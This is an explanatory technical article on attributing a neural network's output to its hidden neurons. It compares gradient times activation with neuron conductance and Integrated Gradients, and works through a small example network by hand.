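# Gradient Times Activation and Neuron Conductance: Attributing a Network's Output to Its Hidden Neurons

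## Hidden neurons, gradients and Integrated Gradients

Gradient times activation and neuron conductance are two ways of scoring how much a hidden neuron contributes to a neural network's output on one input. Both are attribution methods, which divide the credit for a trained network's output, as positive and negative numbers, among parts of the input or parts of the network. Engineers use these numbers to work out, for example, why a model misclassified an image or which of its many internal units to look at first. Gradient times activation was already in common use when *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) proposed conductance as an alternative. Conductance is built on Integrated Gradients, an earlier method that scores input features.

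### Activations, target outputs and gradients

A neural network is a large function built from many small ones. Its inputs are numbers called input features, such as the pixel intensities of an image or, for text, an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a word). Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the output.

A hidden neuron is a unit in a layer between the input and the output. In the simplest kind of network, it multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative sums with zero. The neuron's activation is its output for a given input.

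A classifier usually has one output per class, but an attribution method explains one number at a time. This number is called the target output, written F(x) for an input x. Dhamdhere and colleagues used the score of the top predicted class before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities that sum to one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026), also uses the score before the softmax. This is a good choice because the softmax makes each class's probability depend on the scores of all the classes, so the probability of "cat" can go up merely because the score for "dog" went down.

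The gradient of the target output with respect to an input feature, ∂F/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which F changes as that feature changes and the others stay fixed. Hidden neurons have gradients too. The network can be split at a layer into a first part that computes the layer's activations and a second part that computes F from them. The derivative of the second part with respect to one activation y is ∂F/∂y. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, finds these derivatives for every neuron in the layer in one backward pass by applying the chain rule layer by layer.

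A neuron's activation, used as the score without the gradient, shows only how strongly the neuron responded to the input. The neuron's effect on the target output also depends on the later layers, and if every later weight on the neuron is zero, it has no effect. Dhamdhere and colleagues also point out that a ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, though the neuron can push the target output up or down, so the activation cannot separate support for a class from evidence against it.

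They also tested how well activation predicts the effect of removing neurons. On 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, they removed filters (groups of neurons that share weights) from an image classifier one at a time and recorded how far the target output fell. The correlation between a filter's activation and that fall was 0.07, which means almost no relationship. The test used a small sample and a single network, but the argument about sign applies to any network built from ReLUs.

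### Three questions about contribution

The question "How much did this contribute?" can mean at least three things. Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative. The review contains the phrase "not good", the target output is the score for "negative", and one hidden neuron responds to negation.

- How much does each input feature contribute to the target output? Here that means how much of the score comes from the word "not" and how much from "good". Integrated Gradients is a method for this question and gives one number per feature.
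- How much does each hidden neuron contribute to the target output? Here that means how much of the score is due to the negation neuron. Gradient times activation and total conductance both give one number per neuron.
- How much does each input feature contribute to the target output through one particular neuron? Here that means how much of the credit for "not" passes through the negation neuron. Neuron conductance gives one number for each pair of feature and neuron, and summing those numbers over the features yields the neuron's total conductance.

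The literature does not distinguish these clearly. Dhamdhere and colleagues use "conductance" both for a neuron's total and for its share of one feature's credit. *Algorithm Descriptions*, a documentation page for the open-source attribution library Captum, lists total conductance under layer attribution, as "layer conductance", and neuron conductance under neuron attribution. It defines neuron attribution as the contribution of each input feature to the activation of a particular hidden neuron, a definition that fits neuron conductance poorly. The word "not" may strongly activate the negation neuron, but if that neuron has no effect on the score, the word's neuron conductance is zero.

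### The baseline

A contribution only makes sense by comparison with something. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They start from the way people assign blame, which is to compare an outcome with what would have happened without the supposed cause. A pixel can't be left out of a network's input, since it must have some value, so they use a baseline, a reference input x′ that represents the absence of information. They suggest a black image for images and an all-zero embedding for text.

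They advise picking a baseline where the target output is close to zero, so that the attributions describe the output itself and not just its difference from the baseline's output. A near-zero output is not enough, because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that its score for "elephant" drops to zero, and the photograph would still be full of visual information. They therefore also ask that the baseline carry no signal.

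Integrated Gradients can give different attributions for the same network and input, depending on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with F = x1·x2 at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns 1/2 to each feature. With the baseline (1, 0), it assigns 0 to x1 and 1 to x2, because only x2 differs between the baseline and the input. Both results are valid because they attribute the change in F from different baselines.

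The same property can cause trouble, because a feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline always gets zero attribution. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) give two examples in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. With a black baseline, black pixels get no credit even when they make up the object. With a baseline of zeros on medical data, a patient whose blood sugar is 0 would get no attribution for blood sugar, although that reading would be fatal.

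### Integrated Gradients

Multiplying the gradient at the input by each feature's change from a baseline can give a score of zero to a feature that changed the output. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. Between the baseline x = 0 and the input x = 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and only x could have caused the change. But the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so any score that multiplies by it is also zero. This is called saturation, where the output depends on a quantity but the gradient at the actual input is near zero.

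Saturation occurs in real networks as well as toy functions. Sturmfels and colleagues gradually brightened a picture from black to its normal state and plotted the correct class's score in Inception V4, an image classifier. The score rose early and then barely changed.

Integrated Gradients (IG) deals with this by collecting gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the input. The attribution to feature i is

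IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and IG multiplies it by the change in the feature, which is the factor in front. For the saturated function above, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2. The feature changes by 2, so its attribution is 1, which equals the change in the output.

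Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, but they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

### The axioms behind the method

It is hard to judge an attribution method by experiment, because an odd-looking score may come from a fault in the method or from odd behaviour in the model. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore argued from axioms, properties that any reasonable method should have. Four of them matter here:

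- Completeness: the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the target output at the input minus the target output at the baseline.
- Linearity: if one network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of their attributions.
- Insensitivity to irrelevant variables: a feature on which F does not depend gets an attribution of zero. (Sundararajan and colleagues call this Sensitivity(b); later papers often say "dummy".)
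- Implementation invariance: two networks that produce the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, however different their internals are.

IG has all four properties, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives short proofs. The formula uses only the gradients of F, which do not depend on how the network computes F. Differentiation and integration are both linear. An irrelevant feature has a gradient of zero all along the line.

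Completeness follows from the chain rule. As α increases, F changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all features, of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in F. Integrating the sum term by term gives the IG attributions, so the attributions must add up to that change. If the computed attributions do not add up to the change in the target output, the sum used to approximate the integral had too few points.

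IG is implementation invariant for input features, which means that it gives them identical scores in any two networks that compute the same function. This property can't extend to hidden neurons in general, because the two networks may contain different neurons, and no method can match the scores of neurons that exist in only one of them. A neuron's score therefore always depends partly on how the network implements its function.

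Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that path methods, which accumulate gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, are the only methods that satisfy all four axioms. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that this is false as stated, because the theorem behind it covers only paths on which no feature reverses direction, and paths with reversals also satisfy the axioms. They fixed the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no feature gets a negative attribution if the target output never falls as features move from baseline to input. The correction weakens the argument that competing methods must lack IG's properties, but it doesn't affect the properties themselves.

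### The example network

A small network, constructed for this text, makes it possible to compute every score by hand. It has two input features, x1 and x2, and two hidden neurons:

h1 = (x1 + x2)/2

h2 = max(2·x2 − 1, 0)

F = h1·h2

The first neuron is the average of the two features. The second is a ReLU that stays at zero until x2 exceeds 1/2. The target output is the product of the two activations, not a weighted sum as in a plain network, so each neuron's effect depends on the other's value. The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1).

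At the input, h1 = 1 and h2 = 1, so F = 1. At the baseline, h1 = 0 and h2 = max(−1, 0) = 0, so F = 0. By completeness, the attributions to x1 and x2 must add up to 1.

On the straight line from baseline to input, both features equal α. The table lists what happens at four points on it.

| α | h1 | h2 | F | ∂F/∂x1 | ∂F/∂x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
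| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Up to α = 1/2 the second neuron is off, and both gradients are zero. Beyond that point ∂F/∂x1 = α − 1/2 and ∂F/∂x2 = 3α − 1/2. Each feature moves a distance of 1, so its attribution is simply the integral of its gradient from 1/2 to 1:

IG for x1 = ∫ (α − 1/2) dα = 1/8

IG for x2 = ∫ (3α − 1/2) dα = 7/8

They add up to 1, as they should. The attribution to x2 is seven times that to x1, which is plausible because x1 enters only the first neuron and x2 enters both.

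Multiplying each feature by its gradient at the input would have given 0.5 and 2.5, a total of 3 for an output of 1. This total is too high because the gradients at the end of the line are much larger than their average along it. In the saturated example, the same method gave zero. A sum over 20 evenly spaced points, ending at the input, is much closer, giving 0.1375 and 0.9125, a total of 1.05.

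Both hidden neurons have an activation of exactly 1 at the input, so activation alone would rank them equally. But h1 rose steadily from the baseline to the input, while h2 stayed at zero for the first half of the path and then rose twice as fast as h1.

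## What the product of gradient and activation measures

Gradient times activation takes the later layers into account by multiplying each neuron's activation by the gradient of the target output:

score of h = h · ∂F/∂h

Both factors come from the actual input, and the baseline does not appear in the formula.

The method gives each number that the layer outputs its own score. In a convolutional layer, each filter slides over the image and produces a grid of activations called a channel or feature map. Captum's source code gives the example of a layer with 12 channels of 32 × 32 positions, for which the method returns 12,288 scores per image. Adding up the scores within a channel gives a score for the whole filter.

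Dhamdhere and colleagues give a slightly different formula for this score. They evaluate the gradient at x′ + α(x − x′), a point on the line from the baseline to the input, but don't specify α or integrate over it. Setting α = 1 evaluates the gradient at the input and gives the definition above.

In the example network, F = h1·h2, so the gradient with respect to each neuron is the other neuron's activation. Both gradients are 1 at the input, and each neuron scores 1 · 1 = 1. The scores add up to 2, although the output is 1.

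### Three ways to read the score

The score is easiest to interpret when everything above the layer is linear. The output is then F = w1·h1 + w2·h2 + … + b, and its gradient with respect to h1 is the weight w1, so the score w1·h1 is exactly the neuron's term in the sum. For example, a neuron with activation 3 and weight −2 contributes −6.

This happens in many real image classifiers. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, consider networks whose last convolutional layer feeds straight into a single linear layer. The scores of that convolutional layer are the products that the network adds, along with a bias, to get the class score. The scores of earlier layers are not guaranteed to be terms of such a sum, because nonlinear functions lie between those layers and the output.

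When the upper part of the network is not linear, the score is an estimate of what ablation would do. Suppose someone sets h to zero and leaves the other neurons in the layer as they are. A first-order Taylor expansion, which extends the slope at the current activation as a straight line, estimates the new output:

F(h = 0) ≈ F − h · ∂F/∂h

The drop in the output, F − F(h = 0), is therefore approximately h · ∂F/∂h. Measuring the drop directly takes a separate forward pass for each neuron, but a single backward pass gives the estimate for all of them.

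The estimate is wrong to the extent that F curves between 0 and h. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) derives the same approximation and gives the term it neglects, h²/2 times the second derivative at some point between 0 and h. For example, if F = h² and h = 3, the gradient is 6 and the score is 18, but setting h to zero lowers the output by only 9. The paper drops this term mainly because it takes a lot of computation to calculate, and partly because ReLUs tend to keep it small. In a network made only of linear operations and ReLUs, the estimate is exact as long as no later ReLU switches on or off while h goes to zero.

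The score also measures how sensitive the output is to scaling the neuron's activation. If the activation is multiplied by a factor c, which is normally 1, the derivative of the output with respect to c at c = 1 is exactly h · ∂F/∂h. If a neuron's score is 5, reducing its activation by 1% therefore lowers the output by about 0.05. *RANP* (2021), a method for pruning networks that process three-dimensional data, uses this derivative, with the training loss as F, to decide which neurons to keep.

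Gradient times activation is the hidden-layer form of gradient times input, which multiplies each input feature by its gradient. If the network is cut at a layer, the layer's activations become the inputs of the upper part, and gradient times input on that part gives the scores defined here. Proofs about gradient times input therefore also apply to hidden neurons. For example, *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) proves that gradient times input keeps only a feature's first-order term in the Taylor expansion, while occlusion, which sets the feature to zero, also captures all the higher-order terms that involve only that feature.

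### The sign and the reference activation

A ReLU's activation is never negative, so the sign of its score comes entirely from the gradient. Suppose the negation neuron in the film-review classifier has an activation of 2, and each unit of activation raises the "negative" output by 1.5. The neuron's score is then 3 when "negative" is the target output. If each unit also lowers the "positive" output by 1.5, the neuron's score is −3 when "positive" is the target.

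Some other nonlinear functions, such as tanh, can produce negative activations. A neuron with an activation of −0.5 and a gradient of −2 scores +1, which means the output is higher than it would be with the neuron at zero. So a positive score doesn't always mean that raising the activation would raise the output.

For a ReLU neuron, the product of gradient and activation is the same whether it is measured before or after the ReLU, as *RANP* proves. If the incoming sum is positive, the ReLU passes it on unchanged, so the value and the gradient are both the same before and after. If the sum is negative, the score is zero in both places, because the gradient is zero before the ReLU and the activation is zero after it. With a sigmoid or tanh, the two scores generally differ.

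All of these scores compare the neuron with an activation of zero. Zero is a natural choice for a ReLU because it means the neuron is off, but the neuron may already be on at the baseline. Take h = max(x + 5, 0) and F = h. Between the baseline x = 0 and the input x = 1, the activation rises from 5 to 6 and the output rises by 1. The score is 6, 5 of which comes from activation already present at the baseline.

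A variant fixes this by multiplying the gradient by the difference from a reference activation h′:

(h − h′) · ∂F/∂h

This estimates how far the output would fall if the neuron's activation changed to h′ instead of zero. In the example above, h′ = 5 and the result is 1, which matches the change in the output. The reference value h′ can be the neuron's activation at the baseline input or its average activation over a dataset.

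The difference can also give a non-zero score to a neuron that is off. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), which introduced the attribution method DeepLIFT, describes a ReLU with an activation of 2 at the reference input and 0 at the actual input. The product h · ∂F/∂h is zero for this neuron whatever the gradient, even though switching off may have changed the output. If each unit of activation lowers the output by 1, the variant gives (0 − 2) · (−1) = 2, which is how much the output rose when the neuron switched off.

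DeepLIFT, described in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), uses such differences throughout. It compares every neuron's activation with a reference activation and passes contributions backward from the output to the input. It also replaces ordinary gradients with ratios of finite changes, so it differs from the variant above in both factors.

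No reference value is correct in general. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) compared setting neurons to zero with setting them to their average, in small networks that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Using the average sometimes preserved accuracy better in the first hidden layer, while using zero usually did in the second. Which worked better also depended on the activation function, how the network had been trained and the order in which neurons were removed. An earlier study had found zero better for ReLU networks, but these experiments did not reproduce that result in general.

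### Earlier uses of the product

Researchers multiplied gradients by inputs to explain networks before they multiplied gradients by the activations of hidden neurons. A saliency map shows the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel. *Not Just a Black Box* reported that multiplying these gradients by the pixel values substantially improved the maps, and described the product as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero.

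Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also produces these numbers. It passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons below in proportion to what each added to that neuron's incoming sum. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) restates a proof that, in ReLU networks, a standard form of LRP gives the same input scores as gradient times input. The two match because a ReLU's output divided by its input equals its gradient, which is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. The shares that LRP assigns to hidden neurons are therefore their gradients times activations.

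Molchanov and colleagues used the product for pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller and faster. They removed whole feature maps, and they took gradients of the cost function C, the error that training minimises. To score a map, they averaged h · ∂C/∂h over all its positions and then took the absolute value, so positive and negative products at different positions can cancel. They averaged these scores over training examples, removed the lowest-scoring map, trained the network a little further and repeated the process. On a network that recognised hand gestures in video, this cut the computation by a factor of 12.6 with a 2.5% loss in accuracy.

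They took the absolute value because, in a well-trained network, the gradient of the cost averages out to roughly zero over the training data, and so does the signed product. Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1990, leaves out the first-order term for this reason and uses second derivatives. Molchanov and colleagues pointed out that the product still varies from example to example, and that its average absolute value measures how much. They also ranked feature maps by the measured effect of removing them. Removing the maps with the smallest absolute effect on the cost kept accuracy higher than removing those whose removal raised the cost least or even lowered it.

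The absolute value suits pruning, which aims to leave the network's behaviour unchanged. But it discards the sign, which is needed when explaining a single prediction because it shows whether the neuron supports the class. A follow-up paper, *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019), kept the Taylor approach and added a version with the second-order term.

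*Grad-CAM* (2016) presents another method related to the score, which draws a heat map of the image regions that contribute to a classifier's decision. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions in a channel, multiplies each activation in the channel by that average, and sums the results over channels at each position. A final ReLU sets negative values to zero.

Averaging the gradients first can change which regions stand out. Suppose a channel has two positions with activations 1 and 3 and gradients 3 and −1. Gradient times activation gives 3 and −3, so the second position counts against the class. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM gives 1 and 3, and the second position becomes the brighter of the two.

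Draelos and Carin identified this problem and proposed HiResCAM, which skips the averaging and sums gradient times activation over the channels. When the last convolutional layer feeds into a single linear layer, HiResCAM shows the terms that make up the class score, while Grad-CAM can highlight places that the network did not use. The two maps agree in networks that average each channel into one number just before the linear layer, because the gradient is then the same at every position of a channel and averaging it has no effect. Grad-CAM extends an older method, CAM, that worked only on networks of this kind.

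### When the scores of a layer add up to the output

Scores are easier to use as shares of credit if they sum to the output. Whether they do depends on g, the part of the network above the layer. The output is F = g(h), where h is now the vector of all the layer's activations.

Suppose g consists of linear layers without biases and ReLUs. If all the activations in h double, every weighted sum in the next layer doubles too. ReLUs preserve this, since ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z), and so the output doubles. The same holds for any positive factor c:

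g(c·h) = c · g(h)

A function with this property is homogeneous of degree 1. Differentiating both sides with respect to c and then setting c = 1 gives

Σ hⱼ · ∂F/∂hⱼ = F

where the sum runs over every neuron j in the layer. This is Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, state the result for the input features of a ReLU network without biases. For a hidden layer, only the part above it has to be free of biases. The layer has to carry everything that reaches the output, though. If a skip connection bypasses it, the sum leaves out whatever travels along the bypass.

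Most networks do have biases, and the sum then misses them. A bias acts like a weight on an extra input that is always 1. If c multiplies the activations and all the biases above them, the output scales by c as before, and the same differentiation gives

F = Σ hⱼ · ∂F/∂hⱼ + Σ bₖ · ∂F/∂bₖ

The second sum covers all biases above the layer. For example, if F = max(h1 + 2·h2 − 1, 0) and both activations are 1, the output is 2, but the scores are 1 and 2, which add up to 3. The bias of −1 has a gradient of 1, so it contributes −1 and brings the total to 2.

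This missing part can be large. Batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations inside many networks, uses running averages that Srinivas and Fleuret count as biases. They found these often much larger than the explicit biases, and they report the bias terms alongside the input scores to account for the missing part. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, instead removed the biases from the networks and found that accuracy suffered little in the two application areas they tested. In a network without biases, gradient times input equals Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, so one backward pass gives exactly the result that would otherwise take many passes.

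Biases don't explain the total of 2 in the example network, because the part above its hidden layer, F = h1·h2, has none. There the cause is multiplication. Doubling both activations multiplies the output by four, so F is homogeneous of degree 2. For degree k the derivation above gives

Σ hⱼ · ∂F/∂hⱼ = k · F

and with k = 2 the scores always add up to twice the output. Hesse and colleagues show how this relates to Integrated Gradients. When a function is homogeneous of degree k, its gradient at a fraction α of the way from zero to the input is α^(k−1) times the gradient at the input. The average of α^(k−1) between 0 and 1 is 1/k, so gradient times input is k times too large compared with Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline. Dividing by k would correct it, but a typical network with biases is not homogeneous of any degree.

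The example network shows this double counting. The gradient for h1 is h2, so the score of h1 is h1·h2, which is the whole output. The score of h2 is also h1·h2. Each score correctly estimates the effect of ablating its neuron, since setting either one to zero takes the output from 1 to 0. But the two scores sum to 2, while setting both neurons to zero lowers the output by only 1.

The scores leave out the interaction between the two neurons. Expanding F around the activations (1, 1) and moving both to zero gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. The first 1 is the output, each −1 is a neuron's score with its sign reversed, and the +1 is the interaction term, which is present only when both activations change. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* lists gradient times input among the methods that do not fully account for interaction terms.

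A correct total does not make the individual estimates correct. For example, suppose F = max(h1 − h2, 0) with h1 = 3 and h2 = 1. Because F has no biases, the scores, 3 and −1, add up to the output of 2. But setting h1 to zero would lower the output by 2 rather than 3, because the ReLU stops the output from going below zero. Gradient times activation can therefore add up to the output without predicting the effect of ablation, and the reverse is also possible.

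### Saturation and overshoot

The examples so far involve several neurons, but the score can also fail when each layer has only one, so credit doesn't have to be divided among neurons in a layer. Dhamdhere and colleagues show this with two even smaller networks.

As an example of saturation, let y = 2x be a hidden neuron and z = min(y, 1) the target output, with a baseline of x = 0 and an input of x = 1. This is the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − y) from the discussion of Integrated Gradients. At the input, y is 2 and the gradient of z with respect to y is zero, so gradient times activation gives y a score of 2 · 0 = 0, although setting y to zero would change the output from 1 to 0. Conductance gives y a score of 1.

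The bias decomposition does not help much here. Srinivas and Fleuret apply it to the same function at the same value, and it credits the whole output to the constant 1 outside the ReLU. The total is correct, but the constant was also present at the baseline, where the output was zero.

The score can also overshoot. Let the output be max(y − 1, 0) and let y = 1 + e, where e is a small positive number, so the neuron is just past the point where the ReLU switches on. The gradient is 1, so the score is 1 + e, while the output is e. The score is too large because the Taylor estimate follows a straight line down to −1 at y = 0, where the real output is 0. Conductance gives e, which equals the output.

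Neither example works as printed in the May 2018 preprint, which has z = max(y, 1) where it needs min(y, 1) and sets the overshoot input to 1 − e. The ICLR 2019 version by Dhamdhere and colleagues repeats both errors and states that the gradient in the overshoot case is 1. At 1 − e the ReLU is off, so the gradient is 0.

| Output function | y | Output | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(y, 1), as printed | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
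| min(y, 1), corrected | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| max(y − 1, 0), as printed | 1 − e | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| max(y − 1, 0), corrected | 1 + e | e | 1 | 1 + e |

The argument still holds after the corrections, since both failures are real. The failures also show the limits of Molchanov and colleagues' reasoning for ignoring the remainder. Both functions are piecewise linear, so their second derivative is zero at the input and almost everywhere else. All of the error comes from the kink between the pieces, which can't be detected from the gradient at the input.

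Dhamdhere and colleagues say in the preprint that the overshoot example can be extended to give a score with the wrong sign, but they don't show how. One way is to use F = −y + 2·max(y − 1, 0) at y = 1.5. As y increases from 0, the output falls from 0 to −1 at y = 1, then rises to −0.5 at y = 1.5. The gradient at y = 1.5 is +1, so the score is +1.5, even though the neuron has lowered the output overall.

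Saturation may also explain some confusing results in practice. In *GradCam*, a PyTorch forum thread, a user got a Grad-CAM map that was zero everywhere. The reply suggested that most of the gradients might be negative because the output had saturated, in which case they would not represent importance. It recommended looking at the activations and gradients separately. This also helps with gradient times activation, because a score near zero can come from a small activation, a small gradient or both.

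Whether saturation counts as a failure depends on what the score is meant to measure. For min(y, 1) at y = 2, a score of zero correctly describes how the output responds to a small change in y, but not how much of the output y accounts for. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that both notions of importance are reasonable and prove that no set of scores for the input features can fully satisfy both in general. Their formal version of the first, local notion requires the scores to stay the same wherever the network follows the same linear formula. The gradient meets this requirement, but its product with the activation does not, because the product changes with the activation.

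The conflict appears in a function that equals x1 + 3·x2 while both inputs are at most 1, and 3·x1 + x2 once both are above 1. At (1.5, 1.5) the output is 6, and it is three times as sensitive to x1 as to x2. Gradient times input uses these local slopes, so it attributes 4.5 to x1 and 1.5 to x2. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero attributes 2.5 to x1 and 3.5 to x2, because the output is more sensitive to x2 along most of the path from the baseline. Both pairs of attributions add up to the output of 6.

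## Conductance: the share of Integrated Gradients that passes through a neuron

Gradient times activation fails under saturation and overshoot because it uses the gradient at a single point. Conductance uses gradients along the whole line from the baseline to the input, as Integrated Gradients (IG) does, and divides each feature's IG attribution among the neurons of a layer. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe conductance as the flow of attribution through a neuron.

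### Splitting the gradient by neuron

Take a layer through which the whole computation passes, so that a feature can affect the output only by changing the activations in that layer. The chain rule then splits the feature's gradient into one term per neuron:

∂F/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ ∂F/∂hⱼ · ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ

Each term is the rate at which the feature changes a neuron's activation, multiplied by the rate at which that activation changes the output. In the example network at α = 0.75, the gradient for x2 is 1.75. The route through h1 contributes 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25, because ∂h1/∂x2 is 1/2 and ∂F/∂h1 equals h2, which is 0.5 at that point. The route through h2 contributes 0.75 · 2 = 1.5.

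The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so the IG attribution also splits into one part per neuron. The part that belongs to a neuron h is its neuron conductance for feature i:

Cond(xᵢ, h) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂h · ∂h/∂xᵢ dα

Both derivatives are those at the point x′ + α(x − x′), so they vary as α goes from 0 to 1. Adding up over the features gives the neuron's total conductance:

Cond(h) = Σᵢ Cond(xᵢ, h)

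A feature has zero conductance through every neuron if its value is the same in the input and the baseline. If the values differ, its conductance through a neuron can be nonzero only if there is some stretch of the line between baseline and input where the feature affects the neuron's activation and that activation affects the output. For a group of neurons in one layer, such as a convolutional filter, Dhamdhere and colleagues add up the neurons' conductances.

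### The scores in the example network

In the example network each feature changes by 1, and h2 is off until α = 1/2. All four conductances therefore come from the second half of the line, where h1 = α and h2 = 2α − 1, and each integral below runs from 1/2 to 1:

Cond(x1, h1) = ∫ (2α − 1) · 1/2 dα = 1/8

Cond(x2, h1) = ∫ (2α − 1) · 1/2 dα = 1/8

Cond(x1, h2) = ∫ α · 0 dα = 0

Cond(x2, h2) = ∫ α · 2 dα = 3/4

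| | Through h1 | Through h2 | Sum over neurons (IG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 |
| x2 | 1/8 | 3/4 | 7/8 |
| Sum over features (total conductance) | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |

The rows add up to the earlier IG attributions, 1/8 and 7/8. The columns add up to the total conductances, 1/4 and 3/4, and all the entries together add up to 1, the change in the output. The table also shows that six-sevenths of x2's attribution passes through h2.

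Activation and gradient times activation both scored the two neurons equally, but h2 has three times the conductance of h1. The first half of h1's rise has no effect on the output because h2 is still zero, while h2 rises only when h1 is already between 1/2 and 1.

The individual entries help show what a neuron's effect depends on. Dhamdhere and colleagues visualized them by brightening each pixel according to its conductance through one filter, and found, for example, a filter that highlighted glare in different photographs. Lundstrom and colleagues instead added up each neuron's entries over one region of an image to get the neuron's share of that region's attribution.

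They tried this on a photograph of two traffic lights. They ranked the neurons of a convolutional layer by their share of the IG attribution for the light on the right and set the top 1% to zero. The classifier's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996, but the IG attributions shifted to the light on the left. When they instead zeroed the top 1% by total conductance, the confidence fell to 0.939 and the attributions scattered across the image. One photograph proves little about neurons in general, but here ranking by the share for one region identified neurons that ranking by total conductance did not.

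The full table takes a lot of computation for a real network because it needs the derivative of every neuron with respect to every feature. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) gives an equivalent formula for the totals alone, which needs much less computation.

### Completeness, linearity and insensitivity

The total conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to F(x) − F(x′). The proof adds them up and changes the order of the sums:

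Σⱼ Cond(hⱼ) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (Σⱼ ∂F/∂hⱼ · ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα

The expression in brackets is ∂F/∂xᵢ by the chain rule, so the right-hand side is the sum of the IG attributions. This sum equals F(x) − F(x′) because IG is complete.

This total stays correct when the network has biases, unlike the total from gradient times activation. Take the earlier function F = max(h1 + 2·h2 − 1, 0), and let both activations rise evenly from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Gradient times activation gave 1 and 2, a total of 3 for an output of 2. The ReLU switches on a third of the way along the line, so the gradients are 1 and 2 only for the remaining two-thirds. The conductances are therefore 2/3 and 4/3, which add up to 2.

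The proof uses derivatives, and a ReLU has none where its input is zero. This doesn't matter if the line from the baseline to the input only crosses such a point, since a single point doesn't affect an integral. But the ReLU's input can also stay at zero along the line. This happens with F = max(x1 − x2, 0), a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). Software that sets the ReLU's slope at zero to 0 gives both features an attribution of 0, while a slope of 1 gives them 1 and −1. Both pairs add up to the change in F, which is zero, but the split is arbitrary. Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such lines in their theorem on networks with ReLUs.

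Conductance is also linear in the part of the network above the layer. If F = a·G1 + b·G2, and G1 and G2 both use the same layer, then

∂F/∂h = a · ∂G1/∂h + b · ∂G2/∂h

Integrating preserves the weights in F = aG1 + bG2, so the neuron's conductance for F is a times its conductance for G1 plus b times its conductance for G2. This helps in comparing classes, because a neuron's conductance for the difference between the "cat" and "dog" scores is its conductance for the "cat" score minus its conductance for the "dog" score.

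Dhamdhere and colleagues also consider an output that is itself a weighted sum of neurons, F = a·h1 + b·h2. The gradient for h1 is then a everywhere on the line. What remains of the formula is a times the sum of the IG attributions for h1, treated as a target output of its own, and by completeness that sum is the change in h1. The conductance of h1 is therefore

a · (h1(x) − h1(x′))

Suppose the negation neuron in the film-review classifier feeds directly into the "negative" score with a weight of 1.5, and its activation is 0.5 at the baseline and 2 at the input. Its conductance is the weight times the change in activation, 1.5 · (2 − 0.5) = 2.25.

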